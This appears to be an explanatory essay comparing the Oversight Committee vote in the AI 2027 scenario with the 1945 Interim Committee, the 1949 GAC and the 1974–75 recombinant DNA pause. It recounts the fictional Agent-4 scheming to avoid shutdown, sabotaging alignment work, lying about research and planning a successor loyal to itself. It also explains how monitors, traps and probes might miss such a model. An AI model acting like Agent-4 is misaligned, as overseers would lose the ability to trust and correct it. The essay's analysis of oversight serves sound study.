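# The Oversight Committee vote in AI 2027 compared with real small committees that judged dangerous technologies

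## The committee vote in AI 2027 and three real bodies to set beside it

AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a serious forecast. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it hands more and more of its research to AI systems it has built. In October 2027 the story splits into two versions. The Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and government officials, votes on whether to keep using an AI that some of OpenBrain's own researchers believe is working against them. The vote leads to human extinction in one version and to an age of plenty in the other.

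The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. People well outside the AI field read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Small groups have judged dangerous technologies before. In 1945 a committee under the Secretary of War advised on the atomic bomb, and in 1949 a panel of scientists advised against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with genes, and the following year many of the same people worked out how to resume them. We can compare the fictional committee with these real ones to ask how much of its behavior has precedent, and whether about ten people should make a decision this large.

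### Agent-4 and the trouble with its training

In September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system is Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Each week they make roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress, which comes from better training methods rather than more hardware, and the human staff can barely follow it. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

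Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. OpenBrain trains its models on the Spec, a document that sets out the goals and rules they should follow, but it cannot look inside the finished network to confirm that the training worked. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest, so it rewards both.

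The website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes step by step how training might go wrong. Early training gives the model a helpful, harmless and honest character. Long practice at carrying out complicated tasks on its own then distorts that character. Its idea of honesty comes to allow convenient phrasing, or a lie where the task needs one. Habits such as gathering resources and flattering people begin as means to being helpful. But reasoning each time from "be helpful" to "gather resources" takes computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning and the habit becomes a goal in itself.

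In AI 2027, Agent-3, the previous model, is already misaligned in this way, but it does its job and doesn't scheme. The Agent-4 copies, as a collective, recognize that their aims differ from OpenBrain's, and they act on it. Those aims are roughly to keep doing AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape its data center because it has a better option. If it keeps looking trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, and it can build Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec.

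AI 2027 labels all this speculation and says the literature has no consensus on what goals early systems of this kind would have. But one can doubt the details and still take the committee's problem seriously, because it arises whenever a company can't verify its AI's goals and has some reason to worry about them.

### From the memo to the committee room

Agent-4 is more or less caught when Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test and monitor it, finds several anomalies that look bad together, though none is proof on its own. AI 2027 adds that in reality such scheming might very plausibly go unnoticed. OpenBrain's alignment researchers, whose job is to make the models follow the Spec, write an internal memo making the case for concern.

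In a series of tense meetings, the safety team argues for suspending Agent-4 pending more tests, bringing back Agent-3, and using Agent-3 to design a system that people can understand, even if that system is less capable. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is close behind, and they fear that stopping alone would give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." This is the first time the public hears of Agent-4. The article also covers the system's skill with biological weapons, its persuasiveness and its ability to do most white-collar jobs, and the backlash is enormous. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and alignment researchers. Allied governments discover that Washington has been showing them obsolete models,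 and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

In AI 2027, the White House is nervous because AI has repeatedly progressed faster than it expected over the past year. Officials worry about Agent-4, OpenBrain's growing power and jobs. The government expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body that includes several government employees alongside the company's leadership. The government also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

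Much of this depends on the leak, which broke the rules. OpenBrain's leaders had already heard the safety team's case in September and had not stopped. The leak gets the researchers a second hearing, before a different set of people.

At that hearing they urge the committee to stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 at all, even inside the company. Research that once took years now takes weeks, and they consider that pace too dangerous. They also warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that OpenBrain has come to rely on it for nearly everything, and that an AI takeover is a serious risk if the company goes on trusting it.

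Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take physical attacks, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise. Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring, and OpenBrain would continue at almost full speed. This is realistic committee politics, because the plan gives worried members a visible concession and the other side nearly everything it wants. But it may not address the risk, because it relies on further training for a system whose training has already failed once, in a way nobody could see from outside.

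### Two endings, both 6–4

The committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. It gives no reasons for the vote to continue beyond the arguments in the briefing. The two decisions are also not exact opposites. The worried researchers had asked for a complete stop, but even the committee that sides with them leaves Agent-4 running for a while under restrictions. The committee that votes to continue gets something close to the chief executive's compromise, a handful of quick fixes that make the warning signs go away.

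In the race ending, Agent-4 is replaced by a successor loyal to it. Humans willingly give this successor more and more control of government and industry, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, researchers expose Agent-4, replace it with more transparent systems and eventually build a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at everything) that obeys an enlarged Oversight Committee. A settlement with China then leads to a period of rapid growth.

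AI 2027 never states how many people sit on the committee. The six-to-four vote implies ten members only if everyone attended and nobody abstained. Later, the slowdown ending gives a range of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, but that describes the committee after OpenBrain has absorbed its American competitors, so it doesn't establish the committee's size in October.

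In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project notes that the company leaders and senior defense officials who make the decision would give up a lot of power by slowing down. That makes the slowdown vote the harder one to explain, and it may be why AI 2027 uses public outrage to bring it about.

### What the authors make of their own story

AI 2027 says at the branching point that its happier ending is not a recommendation. The race ending came first and followed what seemed most plausible. The happier ending, written afterward, starts from the same October and follows what seemed most likely to leave humans in control instead. AI 2027 rejects many of the choices in both endings, though it considers slowing down better than racing.

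Although the committee's vote is 6–4 in each ending, AI 2027 treats racing as the more likely course. The count seems to be a narrative device to show that the decision was close. AI 2027 acknowledges how little can be known this far into the scenario, and compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The scenario still drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on comments from over 100 readers.

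The AI Futures Project is uneasy about the slowdown ending for reasons beyond its plausibility. A handful of people end up in command of a superintelligence, and things go well because they choose to use it well. The group's summary introduces this turn with the word "Thankfully." In 2026, the group's *AI 2040* described the earlier scenario as predicting "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power." On that reading, the committee's good decision in October 2027 also gives it a power nobody should have.

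The date in the title was never a firm prediction either. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as capable as people across the board). Their median estimates at publication were somewhat later. The forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

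The latest revision is much sharper. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, was about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update converts this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which would put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given a speedup that large by November a chance of under 4%.

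All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Agent-4 is such a system, and the scenario places the milestone in August 2027, two months before the vote. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and allow for errors in the modeling, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, although Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

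*AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, had laid out that agreement. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In announcing it, the project explained that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and that their action delays it until 2040. (By the group's November forecasts, even 2030 looks late.) The plan centers on a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and in the open, sharing, as Kokotajlo told Axios, "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a trained AI.

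This is more than a promise because each side could verify the other's compliance. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, describes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Each country would keep its AI chips in declared data centers that the other could audit, and auditors at the chip factories would check that new chips went there too. The United States could then be confident that it could inspect at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would know where almost all of America's were.

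The group now recommends something close to the treaty that the committee's briefers dismissed. The briefers had a point, since nobody could build an inspection system within OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent. By the time the Oversight Committee meets, its members can no longer choose the option the group considers best, and the fault lies with decisions made, or not made, well before October.

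### Three bodies that really met

The Interim Committee is the best known of the real bodies but the worst fit, because it had to advise on how to use a weapon, not on whether to slow its development. Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed it in May 1945, when the atomic bomb was nearly ready, to consider the bomb and postwar atomic policy. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without prior warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Two weeks later its Scientific Panel, four leading physicists from the bomb project, reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. The committee's record is therefore evidence of how a few people reason in secret and under pressure, but it offers little evidence of how they respond when someone asks them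 to stop.

Four years later the General Advisory Committee (GAC) did face a question about whether to go ahead. It was the panel of outside scientific and technical advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program after the war. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb at the end of August 1949, and the AEC wanted to know whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called "the Super." At the end of October the eight members present unanimously advised against it, though they disagreed about whether America should renounce the weapon unconditionally. President Truman went against their advice in January 1950, and the United States set off its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. Of the three real cases, this one is closest to the vote in AI 2027 because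 it involved a feared rival, a weapon that did not yet exist and a proposal to hold back. Unlike the Oversight Committee, the GAC could only advise.

The biologists of 1974 got the pause they asked for. Researchers had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared that bacteria carrying the new combinations might spread disease. At the request of the National Academy of Sciences, Paul Berg of Stanford gathered a small group to consider the danger. In July 1974 the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer certain experiments, including putting new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacteria and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 a second committee under Berg brought about 150 people to the Asilomar conference center in California. The conference concluded that most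 of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. The biologists asking for restraint were mostly the ones who would have to practice it, whereas the worried researchers at OpenBrain have to persuade a committee that outranks them.

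## Who sat on each body and who chose them

AI 2027 doesn't name any members of the Oversight Committee, and the worried OpenBrain researchers who try to persuade the committee have no seat on it. The real bodies were about as small, and we know who belonged to each.

| Body | Members | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee, October 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees (ten people if everyone voted) | The government and OpenBrain, under their contract |
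| Interim Committee, 1945 | Henry Stimson (chair), Ralph Bard, Vannevar Bush, James Byrnes, William Clayton, Karl Compton, James Conant, George Harrison | Stimson, with President Truman's approval |
| Scientific Panel, 1945 | Arthur Compton (Karl's brother), Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer | The Interim Committee |
| GAC, 1949 | Oppenheimer (chair), Oliver Buckley, Conant, Lee DuBridge, Fermi, I. I. Rabi, Hartley Rowe, Glenn Seaborg, Cyril Smith | The president |
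| Berg group, April 1974 | Paul Berg (chair), David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder | Berg |
| Asilomar organizers, February 1975 | Berg (chair), Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Roblin, Maxine Singer | Mostly carried over from the Berg group; the organizers added Brenner themselves |

### How they got their seats

Stimson was hardly a neutral chairman, since he had answered directly to the president for the whole bomb project since May 1943, as he explained in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947). Harrison, his special assistant, ran the meetings when Stimson was away. Byrnes held no office at the time and sat as Truman's personal representative. Bard was under secretary of the Navy, and Clayton was an assistant secretary of state. The other three managed science for the war effort: Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research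 and Development, Karl Compton headed its field service, and Conant chaired the National Defense Research Committee.

Civilians were chosen partly for appearances. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, as saying that the purpose was less to get the committee's advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, still attended several meetings. In the Harry S. Truman Library's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990), the committee's secretary recalled that Stimson never asked the members whether to use the bomb, because he considered that a question for himself and Marshall. Arneson was speaking 44 years later, and the committee did give its opinion on June 1, but his account is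 consistent with what Groves said.

That March, an official whose name Stimson later removed from the record had sent Roosevelt a memo proposing a more independent review. The official had heard rumors that Bush and Conant had sold the president "a lemon," and wanted outside scientists to check whether the project was sound. Stimson thought the memo "rather silly." He answered it by giving Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists already on the project, including four Nobel laureates, and pointing out that practically every physicist of standing was working on it. That was a fair defense of the physics, but it also meant that almost nobody qualified to review the project was independent of it.

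The Oversight Committee has the same weakness, because the executives who need overseeing are members.

The GAC was different because it already existed. Its October 1949 meeting on the hydrogen bomb was its seventeenth. Its members had jobs outside the AEC, and they were appointed before the Soviet test, so nobody could have picked them for their views on how to answer it.

Berg's authority came from other scientists. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), participants at a June 1973 conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the new hazards. The academy's life sciences committee asked Singer, who had co-chaired the conference, who should lead the study, and she suggested Berg. He then picked the six people who met with him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 17, 1974. He also drew up the final invitation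 list for Asilomar, which included about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries. This was an efficient way to find people who understood the experiments, but it relied heavily on Berg's judgment of who mattered.

### What they stood to gain

OpenBrain's executives all have a personal reason to keep going, since they would lose power in a slowdown. The officials' interests are more mixed, because they are wary of OpenBrain and must answer to an angry public. AI 2027 doesn't say how many seats each side has. If the committee has ten members and no more than five are officials, at least one company leader must have voted for the slowdown.

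On the Interim Committee, five of the eight members had helped run the bomb project, worked for Stimson or held senior posts in wartime research. All four members of the Scientific Panel had held important positions in the bomb project from the beginning. All of them had a stake in the bomb's use, whether or not they expected a profit, because they would have had to justify the project if the bomb had stayed in storage. Stimson wrote that only the production of a military weapon could have justified spending so much time and money during the war, and Bush and Conant already faced rumors that the project was a lemon.

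The people with a more obvious commercial interest came as guests and had no vote. The history *The Interim Committee Report* lists four executives at the June 1 meeting: Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide. Carpenter had overseen DuPont's part in the bomb project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*. The executives helped the committee judge how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants. But the committee was also planning postwar atomic policy, and companies like theirs could expect a part in it.

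The scientists also had a stake in future atomic research. Notes of the Interim Committee (1945) list only four members at the July 19 meeting: Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Harrison. They considered a memo, which Bush had prepared with Conant, asking the Scientific Panel to study the future program of atomic research in detail. The scientists who had carried out the research would thus be advising its managers on how much more to do.

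The GAC members present did not show the same enthusiasm, and none endorsed a crash program to build the Super, although it would have brought most of the members' professions money and influence. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was designed, and Smith had led its metallurgists. Fermi had built the first nuclear reactor, Seaborg had helped discover plutonium, and Conant had supervised the bomb effort from Washington. DuBridge and Rabi had led wartime radar research. Rowe was an engineer and executive at United Fruit, and Buckley was president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Buckley's position was the most awkward, because Bell's parent company, AT&T, took over management of the Sandia weapons laboratory two days after the GAC reported, although it did so without profit.

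They still supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) called for studies of how to produce more material for atomic bombs, a stronger effort to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a new project to produce neutrons. Neutrons could make tritium for the Super or plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, so the two programs would have competed for them. A desire to protect the weapons they already knew how to build may have made restraint easier for the members, but it wouldn't explain why the majority wanted the United States never to build a Super.

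All seven members of the Berg group were working biologists, and several had a direct interest in the experiments they wanted to pause. Berg's laboratory had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He postponed that work in 1971 after Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. Fredrickson describes Watson, the director at Cold Spring Harbor, confronting a young government virologist, Andrew Lewis, that same summer for withholding, on safety grounds, samples of viruses that carried SV40 genes.

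### The Stanford patent

The most awkward conflict of interest at Asilomar was a patent application that most of the scientists there did not know about. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had joined pieces of DNA and copied them inside bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, uses Stanford's files to reconstruct how the application came about. The university's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, read about the technique's commercial promise in the *New York Times* and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the invention to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974. In July he and Boyer signed the Berg group's letter. Stanford applied for the patent in November, while the pause was still in force.

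The university applied when it did because it was about to miss the filing deadline, but that does not explain why the application was kept quiet. Berg knew about the patent effort and had reservations about patenting academic work. The historian Matthew Cobb, whom Yi cites, argues that Berg feared publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Two weeks before the conference, Reimers wrote to a Stanford administrator about how it looked to file for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow." At Asilomar, Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments and refused to sign away a claim to the invention, asked Cohen about the application, but Cohen would not discuss it.

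Cohen said he would not profit personally, and Stanford's lawyer said the same of both men. But Boyer had been considering making human insulin by gene cloning as early as 1974, and in April 1976 he co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Neither man belonged to the Berg group or helped organize Asilomar, so the patent isn't evidence that the people who called for the pause were secretly working to profit from the technology. The conference's chairman, however, knew about a financial interest that most participants had no chance to consider.

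### Experts on the technology, if not the danger

On the second day at Asilomar, a panel led by Richard Novick presented a long and very cautious plan for classifying experiments on bacteria. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the panel members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms "capable of causing epidemic disease". They admitted that they probably all had too little.

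He had a point, because knowing how to splice genes didn't teach molecular biologists how a disease would spread. Fredrickson notes that many had received only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes, and that some laboratories still transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube by mouth.

Anderson was not neutral either. The version of the Berg letter in *Nature* was accidentally missing a word, which made it seem to ban research he had been doing for years, and he had complained in print that the letter was pompous. He also thought the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was fairly safe. Experience with disease didn't lead everyone to the same answer. Stanley Falkow, who also had medical training, was among the more cautious participants.

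In 1945, the four physicists on the Scientific Panel reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in war. In the same report, they denied having any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised. In AI 2027, the people with the most relevant knowledge brief the committee but have no vote. They are the roughly ten researchers inside OpenBrain's secure project who have at least a year's experience in aligning very advanced AI.

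### Who had no seat

Nobody at Asilomar represented the public. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. Daniel Singer, who was married to one of the organizers, arranged a panel of a few lawyers, who spoke about liability and regulation. About six of the scientists worked for companies or company-backed institutes, including Merck and General Electric. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later complained that there were no ecologists with a global point of view.

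On the third morning of the conference, an open letter circulated from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. The signers said they did not believe molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone," and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The signers understood the science, and one of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the team that first isolated a gene, in 1969. The conference held no formal discussion of the letter.

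The organizers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who belonged to a branch of the same group. When a working-group chairman asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research. The organizers didn't invite him. Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. This limited the meeting to questions that molecular biologists could hope to answer in three and a half days, but it also removed the best reason to invite anyone else.

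In 1945, most of those excluded from the decision were excluded because of secrecy. As a senator, Truman had accepted the War Department's refusal to tell him about the project. Even scientists on the project had trouble being heard. Researchers at its Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, which argued for a demonstration of the bomb instead of a surprise attack on Japan. Their objections reached the committee through the Scientific Panel, which the museum's history says Stimson's committee created partly to calm discontent among project scientists. The panel disagreed with the report, and according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on June 21. Britain had no seat on the committee either. On July 4, it agreed to the bomb's use through the Combined Policy Committee (1945), a separate Allied body chaired by Stimson.

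The GAC also met in secret. It consulted the AEC, the State Department and senior military officers, but not the public. Unlike the Interim Committee, it asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to tell the world that building the Super would be wrong.

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee grows after it votes to slow down. OpenBrain needs more computing power to stay ahead of DeepCent, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to close down the most advanced projects at five rival American companies. The Act lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain buys most of the rivals' computing power, and their leaders join the project in return for not fighting the move in court. The committee now has 10 to 20 members, including the president and executives from the rival companies.

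AI 2027 describes the new leadership as full of big egos and conflicts of interest. A few fantasize about taking over the world, perhaps by secretly training the AIs to be loyal to them. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee then makes rules that protect its members from one another but don't protect people outside it. All members must approve changes to the Spec, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI. During the 2028 election, the president and several allies sit on the committee, while the opposing candidate has few supporters there. Enough members still vote to give both parties equal access to the AI, some out of idealism and some because a whistleblower might expose them if they didn't.

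The new committee seats go to executives who could have caused trouble in court. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers after the slowdown vote, but AI 2027 mentions no seat for any of them.

### Do insiders favor going ahead?

The GAC and the Berg group are counterexamples to a common charge against such committees, that people who build a technology will always vote to continue. Insiders also raised most of the early alarms about recombinant DNA, because hardly anyone else knew what was happening in the laboratories. The Interim Committee does fit the charge. Bard, the one member who later objected to bombing without warning, came from the Navy and not from the bomb project.

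The biologists' pause may have had a selfish motive, but Yi offers no evidence that Berg was trying to slow down rivals. In 1973 John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of it only after they had finished, and was upset to lose credit for being first. The letter he organized the next year restricted some of Cohen and Boyer's antibiotic-resistance work, but it also restricted experiments with animal viruses, which Berg had wanted to do himself. Other insiders gave up work as well. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he was already doing and argued for tighter restrictions than the Berg group had proposed.

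How much members would lose by stopping seems to explain more than whether they were insiders. Berg could postpone one line of research and carry on with others. The GAC's members had careers outside the AEC, and they could oppose the Super while recommending more atomic bombs. Stimson and OpenBrain's leaders would have had to give up their main task, since he had spent two years responsible for a single weapon and they had staked their company on staying ahead.

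Even that is only a tendency. Conant, Fermi and Oppenheimer helped recommend using the atomic bomb in 1945 but opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949. They had as much invested in nuclear weapons in 1949 as in 1945, but the country was no longer at war and the hydrogen bomb did not yet exist.

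## What the members were told and what they could not know

In 1945 and again in 1949, physicists advised on a bomb that nobody had yet set off. Committees that judge a new technology normally lack some facts. Members can get a fact that someone already has by asking the right person or insisting on access, but if nobody has it, they must wait for an experiment, which may itself be what they fear.

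### The case against Agent-4

OpenBrain has doubts about its models long before Agent-4. When the company finishes an earlier model, Agent-1, in late 2025, its alignment team already wonders whether the model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things the company can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a conclusive answer would require mechanistic interpretability, the reading of a network's internal workings, and that the techniques aren't good enough. So the researchers put the model in various situations and look for clues in its behavior. They catch Agent-1 flattering them, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed a task.

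Two years later the method is much the same, but Agent-4 is far harder to study. Its copies reason in a dense internal code instead of English, and even Agent-3 struggles to follow it, so the evidence in the safety team's memo is indirect. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, although noise ought to make them worse. One explanation is that Agent-4 normally subtly sabotages its work on those tasks. Interpretability probes, which work a little like brain scans, also suggest that the copies often think about deception and AI takeover.

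Neither result proves much alone. A loyal model would also have to think about deception if it were studying AI safety or writing a story about a rogue AI. A system this large will also produce false alarms constantly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one piece of work in 100,000, and each of the 300,000 copies produces 100 pieces a day. The detector would raise 300 false alarms a day even if Agent-4 were completely trustworthy.

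The strength of a warning sign depends on how much more often it would appear in a scheming model than in a loyal one. A committee member who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming should raise that to 50% after seeing a sign four times as likely in a scheming model. A second sign of the same strength should raise it to 80%, but only if it is independent of the first. If both signs come from the same harmless quirk, the second adds almost nothing. The safety team's case rests on several anomalies that look bad together, so its strength depends heavily on whether they have a common cause, and nobody on the committee is equipped to judge that.

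Catching Agent-4 misbehaving would be better evidence. OpenBrain sets traps in which the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. But an AI clever enough to scheme may recognize a trap and behave well until the test is over, so a loyal model and a very good liar would both be expected to pass. A failed test would be more informative, though Agent-4's defenders could still object that the researchers had contrived the situation.

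The copies produce far more than the human researchers can read, so Agent-3 does much of the monitoring, investigates the warning signs and summarizes them for the staff. Agent-3 is less capable than the system it watches, and it is misaligned too, even if it isn't scheming. The officials on the committee therefore depend on information that passes from Agent-3 to the safety team, and then to executives who want to continue.

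OpenBrain also withholds information. Early on, it says that AI that can do AI research is dangerous, and gives this as a reason not to tell the public about such systems. Its models are best at research, so outsiders learn about the most advanced systems later and later. The whistleblower ends much of that secrecy in October, but the leak can't reveal whether Agent-4 is loyal, because OpenBrain doesn't know.

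In the slowdown ending, the company cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so they have to communicate in English and can no longer coordinate easily. Researchers fairly quickly discover that Agent-4 has been lying about its interpretability research, which could have given them a lie detector to use on Agent-4. The researchers get this proof only because the committee was willing to slow down before having it.

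After that vote, all the members can read the logs of every interaction with the models. This access would have helped little in October, because they could have read everything Agent-4 wrote without learning what it was thinking.

### What the Interim Committee heard about the bomb

The Interim Committee could have learned much more about its weapon from people already working on the project. It met for more than five hours on May 31, 1945. According to the summary of the minutes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), its members discussed the stages of the project, secrecy, whether to inform the Soviet Union and what to do about "undesirable scientists." They also discussed what the bomb would do to Japan. According to the minutes, someone remarked that the effect of one atomic bomb on an arsenal would not differ much from that of an ordinary air raid of the time.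 Oppenheimer replied that it would look tremendous, with a brilliant light rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet.

He added that neutrons from the explosion would be dangerous to life for at least two-thirds of a mile. The historian Sean Malloy, in *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (2012), found no other mention of radiation during the committee's existence. He also found no evidence that anyone told its members about fallout or about gamma rays, which scientists knew could kill at a longer range than neutrons, or that the members knew survivors could fall ill and die later.

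Doctors and biologists in the Health Division of the project's Chicago laboratory did know what radiation does to animals and people. They had spent the war studying it because they had to protect workers near the first reactors. But Groves strictly limited communication between sites, so the Health Division and the bomb's designers at Los Alamos knew little about each other's work. Many physicists still believed that the body could recover fully from radiation damage.

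Early estimates of the atomic bomb's effects left out radiation partly out of habit. In December 1941 the chemist George Kistiakowsky wrote an early study of the bomb's destructive effects and deliberately limited it to the explosion, because ordinary bombs had nothing comparable to the radiation. Military planners had years of data on blast and a shared vocabulary for it, so later estimates also focused on blast. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who helped with the target planning, later recalled the assumption: "Any person with radiation damage would have been killed with a brick first."

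That was wrong, and scientists could have shown it before Hiroshima. On August 24, two Health Division scientists, Paul Henshaw and Robert Coveyou, wrote that many people had probably received dangerous doses in places where they might have survived the blast. They had no access to the victims and worked from data gathered before the bombing. Malloy treats their memo as evidence that the sickness was roughly predictable, and that seems right.

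Oppenheimer knew more than he appears to have told the committee. In a May 11 memo, he estimated that radiation would be lethal within about six-tenths of a mile and injurious within a mile, and he warned that rain could bring radioactive material down near the target. His recommendations covered American aircrews and any troops who might enter the area, but not the Japanese.

Groves later passed even less information to his superiors. On July 25 Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told him that troops could attack across a bombed area only under strict conditions, including a steady wind, armored vehicles and monitoring ahead of the advance. Five days later Groves told Marshall that troops could probably move through at once, on foot if necessary. Malloy doubts that Groves knowingly deceived Marshall and suspects wishful thinking and a long habit of ignoring anything that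 didn't help produce the bomb.

Malloy thinks fuller information might at least have affected the committee's discussion of how to use the bomb, by making the weapon seem closer to poison gas. But the members had already agreed to target a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, so they had accepted that many civilians would die. It seems more likely that they would have argued longer about a warning than recommended against using the bomb. After the attack, an honest account of radiation could also have helped Japanese doctors treat the survivors.

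In June 1945, no one could be sure that an atomic bomb would work. The first test was six weeks away, and even that test, on the ground in New Mexico, couldn't prove that a bomb dropped from an airplane would explode. Admiral William Leahy, one of Truman's closest military advisers, told the president, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." This uncertainty affected the advice, because Stimson feared that a warning or demonstration followed by a dud would be worse than giving neither.

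### What they did not hear about Japan

The committee and its Scientific Panel were recommending a way to end the war, but the physicists knew very little about how else it might end. "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb," an official study by the Army historian Louis Morton, quotes Oppenheimer's later admission that "we didn't know beans about the military situation." Oppenheimer added that the panel had not known whether other means could make Japan surrender, or whether an invasion was really inevitable.

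Military leaders were asking the same questions. On June 18, two days after the panel's report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, met Truman at the White House to review their plans. Marshall argued for invading the southern island of Kyushu on November 1, and Truman approved. Leahy and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, later said they had not favored an invasion because they thought a naval blockade and bombing could defeat Japan without one.

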